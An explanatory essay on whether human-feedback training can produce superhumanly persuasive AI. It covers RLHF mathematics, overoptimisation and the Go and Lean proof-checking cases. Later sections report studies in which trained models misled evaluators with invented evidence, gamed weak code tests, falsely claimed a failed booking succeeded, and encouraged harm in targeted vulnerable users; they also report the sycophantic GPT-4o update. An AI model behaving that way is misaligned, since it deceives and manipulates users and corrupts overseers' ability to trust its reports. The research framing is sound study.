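# Whether human feedback is a strong enough signal to train superhuman persuasion

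## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI persuasion is the use of AI, today mostly large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, to change what people believe or do. Companies already use these models to write advertising copy, and researchers have had them argue with people one-on-one about politics. The worry in AI safety is about very persuasive systems, which could threaten elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that such a system could also get people to act on its behalf before it was able to act in the world on its own.

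Whether a superhumanly persuasive system can exist depends partly on human minds and partly on training. Developers improve a model by rewarding its good outputs. In chess or algebra, a computer can check immediately which outputs are good, but nobody has a comparably quick and accurate way to signal to a computer that a listener has just changed their mind. The dispute is over how much that matters. Tadepalli thinks it also has implications beyond persuasion, because there is little evidence about how good AI is at most tasks without clear right answers, and persuasion is a rare one where study results can be compared with real-world results.

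### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, and the training process gives that output a numerical score called the reward. The process then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine what it writes) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The model can learn without being shown a right answer, as long as it sometimes produces good outputs and the reward scores them higher than bad ones.

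A verifiable reward is one that an exact automatic check can compute. In a board game, the reward follows from the rules, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In mathematics, it can come from a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. No such check exists for a reply to someone asking about a divorce, so developers ask people to judge replies instead, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

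Suppose a user writes that the city should scrap its bus lanes, and asks what the model thinks. The model drafts two replies. Reply A calls the view understandable and lists the ways bus lanes annoy drivers. Reply B explains that a busy bus lane can carry more people per hour than the car lane beside it, and asks how the user gets to work. A paid rater reads both and picks A, because it is friendlier. That choice is one approval signal. The developer collects a great many of them and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every reply a score r, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

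P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. When the rater picks A, training raises A's score slightly and lowers B's, and over many comparisons the scores come to match how the raters tend to choose. The reward model can then score new replies without anyone reading them. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

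The record of this exchange doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about bus lanes. Training would favour reply A even if it had strengthened the user's existing view and reply B had shifted it. To find out, a researcher has to ask the persuadee (the person the model is trying to persuade) for their opinion after the conversation and compare it with the opinions of a control group who didn't have the conversation. The difference is a belief-change signal, which researchers usually report in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. A researcher can instead record a behaviour signal, which is what the person does, such as buying, donating or signing.

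### The argument that training will stall

The sceptical argument circulates mainly in forum posts and comments, and it has no canonical version. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI went past humans in fields where a machine could compute an exact reward, cheaply and millions of times over. Go and formal mathematics are the cases that bear on this, and they also bear on whether exactness was the ingredient that mattered.
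2. Persuasion has no such reward. The relevant evidence comes from attempts to build one out of measured changes of opinion, out of clicks and purchases, and out of simulated listeners.
3. Human approval, which developers do have in bulk, is a poor substitute. The test here is what models turn into when developers train them hard on ratings.
4. So training will stall near the human level. Contests between current models and expert human persuaders bear on this directly, as does the record of AI persuasion outside experiments.

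The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Defenders of that premise on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI safety informally, give several reasons for it, one of which is lack of practice. A language model learns about people from their writing and from rewards shaped by other people's preferences. That may teach it to predict what a person will say next, but it is less clear that it teaches the model how to change what the person will say, much as years of watching tennis do not teach anyone to serve. Real practice would require hiring enormous numbers of people or finding a cheap stand-in for them. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng, 2025) studies a set-up with such a stand-in, where one model tries to persuade another. Sceptics expect good stand-ins to be scarce and good human data to be very expensive.

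Another objection is that feedback on persuasion takes a long time to arrive. A reader commenting on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong essay about how an AI might gain political power, wrote of persuasion that "it feels like the feedback loop is pretty long", but allowed in the same sentence that reinforcement learning could probably improve it. The commenter predicted that superhuman mathematics will come long before superhuman persuasion, but was unsure even of this because language models already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. This is a guess about which ability will come first, and it is little help in judging whether there is a limit to how persuasive AI can become.

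A model that practises on simulated listeners will also game its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the simulation that no human shares, so its score will rise without it becoming more persuasive to people. But this objection can also support the opposite forecast, that training could succeed. If what is missing is a reward that resists gaming, a company might supply it by training a model on the purchases of a large population of real customers, and an advertising business has a strong incentive to try.

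Developers can measure persuasiveness at scale and train models toward it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They found that post-training (the further training a model gets after learning from raw text) raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, gives its own account in *How do AI models persuade?*. Some sceptics are therefore wrong to make the stronger claim that nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a given reply was, and that developers therefore cannot train for persuasiveness at all. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claims that the signal is expensive, slow to collect, or stops helping after the first gains.

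The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Even if persuasion has no good reward of its own, training will stall only if persuasive skill has to come from training on persuasion, and it might come from other training instead. A model trained with a verifiable reward for mathematics and code may become better at reasoning in general. A model that can bring up the right fact in two seconds also has an advantage over a human debater that doesn't depend on social skill. The more careful sceptics concede both routes. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that little carries over from other training to persuasion. Models' success against people in conversation can't by itself show which kind of training made them good.

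### The opposite forecast

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He gave no reasons, but Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, had given some in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman.

Contrary to the sceptics' second premise, Barnes argues that persuasion is well suited to machine learning because it needs only short interactions and large volumes of feedback are easy to get. A developer could test variants of an advertisement against each other, or pay people to chat with the system and then report their opinions. Barnes prices the paid chats at $20 an hour, so $100 million would buy five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats at about $3.33 each. The model could also start by imitating skilled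 human persuaders. Even if the reward depended on a person's opinion several days later, the learning problem would be much easier than learning to act in the world for months.

The same essay also contains much of the case against the claim. Barnes writes that asking people what they think straight after a persuasion attempt is "not an ideal reward signal", because it captures only a short-term effect and people do not always believe what they say they believe. Data on lasting changes that affect people's actions is harder to collect in quantity, though follow-up surveys are possible. Barnes's forecasts are also tentative. They give a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion becomes feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can do long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance for each of two milder forms. Barnes describes these numbers as very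 made-up. They are also estimates of timing, so a low figure is compatible with expecting the ability to arrive eventually.

Kerry (2022), in *The reward function is already how well you manipulate humans*, offers a more radical reply to the sceptics, which is that the reward they say is missing has been in use all along. The bus-lane example partly supports this view. Reply A won through its effect on a human being, and a model under that pressure will get better at producing the effect, but the effect was a good opinion of the reply. Barnes expects training on naive customer feedback to yield systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce the beliefs they already hold. That may be a dangerous form of manipulation, but it is close to the opposite of moving someone to a new position.

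### Two meanings of "superhuman"

People on both sides use "superhuman" to mean very different things. In the modest sense, a model is superhuman if it beats the best human persuaders tested on the same task. In the strong sense, it would have to move most people on most matters, far beyond what any human could do. A chess program that beats the world champion is superhuman without qualification because the game is the whole task, whereas a model that beats a champion debater over ten minutes of text has won at only a small part of what people mean by persuasion.

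Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion broadly, to include one-on-one argument, mass persuasion, building relationships, hijacking attention and inventing ideologies, with deception allowed. Linch ranks ability in four tiers: the median human, the median professional, the peak human (such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion) and the superhuman. Linch puts current AI somewhere between the first two tiers on this broad definition, while accepting that models outperform experts in narrow experiments. These judgements are consistent because they use different senses of persuasion. Bribery and blackmail are hard to fit into any definition, since an offer of a million dollars works equally well whoever makes it. The interesting comparison therefore holds money and threats fixed and varies what the persuader says.

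For the strong sense, *Risks from AI persuasion* proposes a test that could in principle be run. A person is told that they are about to talk to an AI avatar that may lie and can fake video, and then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI counts as highly competent if there is about an even chance that, for the next few days, the person trusts it above other sources of information. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that this is possible. Humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them, so easy ways to manipulate them should be rare. This objection would hold even if the training reward were perfect. But some people already persuade far better than others, and a single system that combined their separate skills would outdo each of them.

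Persuasion that is superhuman only in the modest sense could still do harm. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI with a small edge could support many ambitious people at once and give more support to those who got ahead. Barnes notes that hours of personal attention are the scarce resource in persuasion today. An AI companion with no more talent than a charismatic spouse could have a large influence if millions of people spent their evenings with it.

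The training question is easier in the modest sense. A contest made up of a short conversation and a survey question measures nearly the same thing as a belief-change reward, so a developer can train on the test. A survey at the end of a chat is weak evidence of lasting trust or of what someone will decide when a great deal is at stake. The optimists have an advantage in both senses, though, because a technique can work on someone who has no idea how it works. A rater who judges replies may fail to recognise one that is better than anything the rater could have thought of, just as a weak chess player cannot grade a grandmaster's move. A persuadee does not have to judge the technique, so a measured change of belief has no built-in cap at the human level, and any cap has to come from defects in the measurement.

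### What can be wrong with a signal

Six properties of a signal matter for training: bias, noise, cost, delay, density and ease of gaming. We can define them using the paid ten-minute chat that Barnes describes.

Bias is a systematic gap between what the signal measures and what the developer wants. For example, some participants will say they agree out of politeness, and adding more participants will not correct that error. Noise is random variation, which more data can reduce. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the conversation, and two versions of a persuader differ in their true effect by 2 points. With n people talking to each version, the standard error of the measured difference is 20 × √(2/n). Reducing it to 1 point, half the true difference, requires 800 people per version, or 1,600 chats. At $3.33 per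 chat, that costs about $5,300, so the $100 million budget would pay for about 18,750 such comparisons.

Reinforcement learning takes a small step on every noisy reward, and the errors cancel over many steps, so it doesn't need to settle each comparison before moving on. Noise still slows progress, and the slowdown gets much worse as improvements shrink. If the next improvement is worth 1 point where the last was worth 2, detecting it takes four times as many people. This is one way a training run could level off in practice without reaching a hard limit.

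Cost is everything the developer pays per reward, including the participant's wage and the control group. Delay is the time between the output and the reward. If a run needed 200 successive updates and each had to wait a week for a survey, the run would last almost four years. A reward model trained on one batch of delayed answers can shorten the wait by predicting later answers immediately, but its prediction errors then become part of the signal.

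Density is how much feedback the model gets for a given amount of behaviour. A ten-minute chat may contain dozens of messages but yields only one number at the end. Working out which messages affected that number is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets harder as the conversation gets longer. Games have the same problem, but a program can replay a game from any position as many times as needed, which is impossible with a person because they can't be returned to the state they were in before a given message.

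Ease of gaming is how readily a model can raise the reward without doing the thing the reward stands for. In the paid chat, it might learn to make disagreement awkward, or to beg the participant for a higher number on the survey. Unlike ordinary bias, gaming grows with training. A measure that tracks real persuasion well across the replies a model writes today can stop tracking it after the model has made a million attempts to find whatever scores highest. Researchers call this overoptimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while the true goal stops improving or gets worse. Spending more on feedback can fix a signal that is merely noisy, but if the signal is easy to game, it also gives the model more attempts at gaming it.

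## Go and formal mathematics: rewards a machine can check

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to surround more territory than the other. There are far too many possible games for a computer to search them all. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had learned partly from the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It began with random moves, and its only reward was the result of each game it played against itself.

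### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of who will win (v). Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs a tree search, which looks ahead 1,600 times and concentrates on the moves that seem promising. After about 0.4 seconds the search produces new move probabilities (π), which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first guess. The program chooses its move from these.
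2. When the game ends, the program scores the board and records the result (z), which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. The program stores every position from the game, along with π and z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

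The fourth step works by reducing this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the parameters (θ) small, so the network doesn't fit the stored games too closely. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to copy.

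In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method to chess and shogi.

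Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to copy human experts. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Predicting experts and outplaying them are therefore different skills, which supports the sceptics' point that a model doesn't learn to persuade just by reading what people write. The result also means that a model can improve beyond what imitation teaches it if a good reward is available.

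### Why one result per game was enough

AlphaGo Zero's reward was sparse and delayed. A game could last up to 722 moves, and at the end the program received a single number, with no information about which moves had mattered. A ten-minute chat followed by one survey question is no worse in this respect, so sparse feedback alone can't make persuasion untrainable.

The program made up for the missing feedback with computation. The network learned to predict the final result from any position, so it could estimate its progress throughout the game, and the search gave it something to learn from at every move. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the finished program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The search works only because the rules of Go let a computer work out exactly what follows from any move. Nobody has such rules for how a listener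 will respond, though a simulated listener might be a rough substitute.

The reward was also exact, meaning that it had neither noise nor bias, but the lack of bias matters more. If noise had made the computer record the wrong winner in a random 10% of games, a certain win would have earned 0.8 on average instead of 1, but better moves would still have earned more than worse ones. The program would have needed about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many games to learn as much from the results. If the computer had instead recorded every winner correctly but biased the reward by adding a large bonus for capturing stones, the program would have learned to chase captures at the expense of winning, and more games would only have made it better at chasing captures. Go shows what training can do with an unbiased reward, but it gives little reason to think that the reward must also be free of noise.

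Noisy results are tolerable only when it is easy to run many trials. The three-day run produced about 19 games per second. At that rate, the 400 games needed to compare two networks would take about 21 seconds, whereas comparing two persuaders in the earlier example took 1,600 conversations with people. Persuasion training could still match Go in total trials, since the $100 million in Barnes's estimate would buy 30 million chats, about the number of games in the 40-day run. But each chat would supply only one survey answer, while each game supplied a training example for every position.

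Self-play also kept the reward informative. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so you can't tell good moves from bad ones by the results. AlphaGo Zero's opponent always matched its strength, even as it improved. A persuasion reward has a partial substitute, because opinions move by degrees. A listener who moves from 20 to 26 on a 100-point scale provides some information even without being won over.

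Even all of this doesn't guarantee success. An earlier program, RLGO, also learned to predict the winner from games of self-play, but it used much simpler methods to represent the board and reached only a weak amateur level. If training on persuasion levels off, the reward may be at fault, but the Go programs show that a weak method can also cause a plateau when the reward is good.

### Turning a proof into a reward

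Mathematics has proof checkers, though unlike Go it has no opponent or final score. The proof checker most widely used in AI research is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the proof.

Suppose the theorem is that there is always a prime number larger than n. The prover might begin by defining p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers up to n. It then has to show that p is larger than n, which follows because dividing n! + 1 by any whole number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Lean displays what remains to be proved at each step, then accepts or rejects the finished proof. A training process can give a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection without anyone reading the proof.

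DeepMind built AlphaProof on this idea, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. It therefore had much more human help than AlphaGo Zero. In the main phase, it tried to prove or disprove statements using a tree search, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. It lost one point for each step, so shorter proofs scored higher.

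The researchers needed a very large number of problems, because mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play can reach everything else. They used a language model to translate about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations could be wrong without harming the training, since a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove. Errors in measuring people are more harmful, because when a participant misreports an opinion, the persuader receives the wrong reward.

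AlphaProof's main training phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. AlphaProof then solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. For each of its three solutions, AlphaProof spent two to three days practising on variants of the problem. This helps because a problem far beyond the program's ability produces only failures under a yes-or-no reward, while easier variants produce some successes to learn from.

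Developers also train ordinary language models with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. For code, the program runs tests instead. These checks are weaker than Lean's because faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer and faulty code can pass an incomplete set of tests.

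### What AI had proved by late 2026

AI mathematics has moved far beyond school competitions. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. In October the company released 722 manuscripts from the same model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and that most took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI attributed most of the results to a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

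On October 26, OpenAI announced three more discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems cannot be solved quickly. The third concerned the mathematical foundations of particle physics.

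The evidence that verifiable rewards produced all of these results is uneven. The published methods show that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof learned from exact rewards. When OpenAI and DeepMind systems reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad, Marcus (2025) noted in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither company had given much detail about how its system worked. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. That claim links the results to training without identifying the reward.

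Lean's role in these announcements doesn't show how the models were trained either, because people can check a finished proof in Lean whether or not it was used in training. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an account of proofs from August 2026, credits the mathematical arguments to the company's model and says staff helped formalise them in Lean. Some of the October manuscripts have no Lean version. Verifiable rewards probably contributed a great deal, given how well they suit mathematics, but AlphaProof is much firmer evidence of what they can do by themselves.

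Even when a proof checker accepts a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem people care about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thought that the Lean code did contain a real solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs. Survey questions can similarly fail to match what the developer wants to know, but with surveys the measurement itself is also unreliable.

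### A person is not a board

A program can examine a Go position any number of times without changing it, but a person gets tired, remembers what has happened and can become suspicious. Each complicates training in a different way.

People get tired, which limits how much practice one person can provide. AlphaGo Zero looked ahead 1,600 times before every move, but nobody will read 1,600 versions of the same sentence. People also remember what they have heard, so the developer can't restart a conversation from the same point and has to try rival arguments on different people. Differences between those people add noise, which means the developer needs more of them but doesn't necessarily bias the results.

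Suspicion is more serious, because it can change what works. If a model finds a trick that succeeds on the first thousand people, later listeners may have heard of it and resist. Adaptation doesn't make learning impossible, since AlphaGo Zero also faced an opponent that kept adapting, but the scoring rule in Go stayed fixed. A suspicious participant may also answer the survey differently, so the persuader's behaviour can distort the measurement as well as the belief.

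Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to games where one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. A persuader can't see what the listener believes, and both of them might benefit from the conversation. Hidden information doesn't rule out self-play, which has also produced strong poker programs, but those programs still had exact rules and an exact count of the winnings.

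The analogy therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the sceptics want. Developers can't replay persuasion attempts as easily as games of Go, and they have no proof-checking kernel to reject false successes. Both problems make training harder, but only a persistent bias in the reward would steer the model away from persuasion however much data the developer bought.

### Whether the skill carries over

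Training on mathematics and code might still help with persuasion, because making a good argument requires finding the relevant facts, anticipating objections and noticing when two claims conflict.

AI companies hope for this kind of transfer. According to Scientific American (2025), the OpenAI team that prepared a model for the 2025 olympiad wanted it to handle ambiguity and nuance as well as complex mathematics. Having that goal isn't evidence that the training achieved it. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that the company used reinforcement learning to teach two 2025 models when and how to use tools, and found them more capable in open-ended situations. Its main examples were visual reasoning and tasks with many steps, which are much closer to the training than changing someone's mind about immigration is.

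Research mathematics provides a somewhat better test. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at problems written by leading experts, where correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* lists at least five of the attempts as having a high chance of being correct. The model had produced long arguments that could not be checked by simply comparing answers. Still, a proof's correctness does not depend on who reads it, whereas an argument that persuades one listener may annoy another.

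Transfer also seems to have limits, even within mathematics. With extra practice on each problem, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, though the same checker had scored both subjects. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, responded to OpenAI's August proofs by warning that success in checkable mathematics doesn't establish universal scientific reasoning. His warning leaves open how much transfer there is.

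The Navier–Stokes proof is more revealing, because explaining something to a reader is close to persuading them. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans". A model could evidently solve a famous problem correctly without giving experts an explanation they could use. It may still have been able to explain the proof, since a model asked to find a proof may write quite differently from one asked to teach it.

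The fifth premise of the sceptical argument, that little carries over to persuasion from other training, has therefore been neither proved nor disproved. A direct test would compare one model before and after training on mathematics and code, with the same instructions each time, by measuring how far each version moves people's opinions. Any gains might well be larger for arguments that depend on evidence than for persuasion that depends on trust, because a listener can recognise a good reason in a single conversation but may need months to decide whom to rely on.

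## Approval ratings as the reward

Developers can cheaply ask many people which of two replies they prefer. Whether this could teach a model to persuade depends on what the ratings reward, which the mathematics of the training defines fairly precisely.

### From ratings to a reward

The formula given earlier for the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elo ratings use the same idea, with players in place of replies. To fit the scores, the developer trains the reward model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one comparison it is

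loss = −log P(rater prefers the reply that the rater in fact chose)

where log is the natural logarithm. In the bus-lane example, the friendly reply A scored 1.2 and the argumentative reply B scored 0.2, which gave A a 73% chance of winning. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training corrects the scores more strongly. The push on each score is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.27 after the expected choice and 0.73 after the surprising one. If 73% of raters pick A in the long run, the pushes cancel out and the scores stay one point apart.

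The developer then trains the language model to maximise the average of

r − λ log(π / π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, π is the probability that the model in training writes that reply, and π₀ is the probability that the original model writes it. The average of log(π / π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the original, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The model that maximizes this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/λ).

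Suppose the original model wrote replies like A 20% of the time and replies like B the other 80%. With λ at 1, the best model writes A 40% of the time. With λ at 0.5 it writes A 65% of the time, and with λ at 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time. When the penalty is this weak, a moderate preference among raters can make the model write A almost every time, even though over a quarter of them preferred B.

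The model learns to write the reply that a rater will prefer while rating it. A reply earns the full reward if its influence lasts until the rater chooses, even if the rater forgets it by the next day or never acts on it. Different people usually rate the later replies, so the model also gains nothing by permanently changing one rater's outlook.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model only estimates what raters would choose, and a language model trained against it will find replies that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They had the gold model label pairs of replies and trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's replies against a proxy and measured the gold score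 at each stage.

The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α reflects how much true reward the early drift brings, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.4, the peak would come at d = 4.5, with a true reward of 1.8. By d = 12.2 the model would be no better than when it started, and more training would make it worse. If a modestly better reward model cut β to 0.3, the peak would move to d = 10.3 and the true reward there would be 3.1, about 70% higher.

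Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The formula fitted their data with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. Smaller models also relied more on simple features of a reply, such as its length.

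It is less clear how much a developer gains by buying more ratings. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but identified no explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. That paper still treats accurate scaling laws as a future goal.

The gold model stood in for human approval, so the peak in these curves marks the point where further training stopped raising the gold model's score, not a limit on persuasion. A developer can often move the peak by collecting ratings of the model's new replies and refitting the reward model. However, more ratings of the same kind don't close the separate gap between pleasing a rater and changing the rater's mind.

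### Raters who can't check the answer

The second gap is small when a rater will approve of an answer only if it is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this case with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They distinguished three rewards that people often confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator thinks it is correct, and the automatic score that stands in for the evaluator during training.

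In their question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for each correct decision and $1.50 for each wrong one. The evaluators could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. At ordinary reading speed they could read perhaps a fifth of that, so they had to rely on the model's argument. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write their own tests for it.

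The researchers trained small models of about 7 billion parameters. For 250 questions per task, people judged the models' output from before and after training. Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover the cases where both versions of the model were wrong.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
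|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: predicted verdicts of earlier evaluators on the same task | 6.0 pp | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers: predicted preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 9.4 pp | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14.3 pp | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers, so they did worse on these questions than if they had tossed a coin. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it argued consistently and invented plausible evidence. One evaluator cited a fabricated statistic as a reason for agreeing. The programming model learned to write tangled code that failed many of the official tests but passed the few that evaluators thought to write.

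Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the approval reward caused the errors.

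The question-answering result is good evidence that training on human approval can teach a model to persuade. The evaluators had a financial incentive to find the truth, and nobody had instructed the model to mislead them. However, they had little time and no prior opinion to defend, which favoured the model. The programming result is weaker evidence, because passing a test can hide a program's faults but involves no argument, and the researchers based the training reward on two tests chosen to imitate human checking.

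### Users who want agreement

A model can win people's approval by endorsing the opinions or wishes they bring to a conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated the model and used the new version in the next round.

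The researchers built four settings. In one, users asked political questions that revealed their views, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them. In a third, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed without the user seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to falsely say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

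In the fourth setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

Ratings thus produced flattery in the first two settings and something much closer to persuasion in the last, because the easiest way to get a thumbs-up differed. A user with a settled opinion rewards agreement. The undecided user's later rating depended on what the user did next, so influencing that decision could improve the rating.

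In a version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed little change. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation.

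No people took part in these experiments. The researchers chose which behaviour the simulated users would reward, and they describe the smoking-style setting as unrealistic. The experiments are strong evidence that training will find manipulative behaviour if ratings favour it, but they don't show how many real users would give such ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later OpenAI tried a related reward on real users. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of what went wrong, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

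The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

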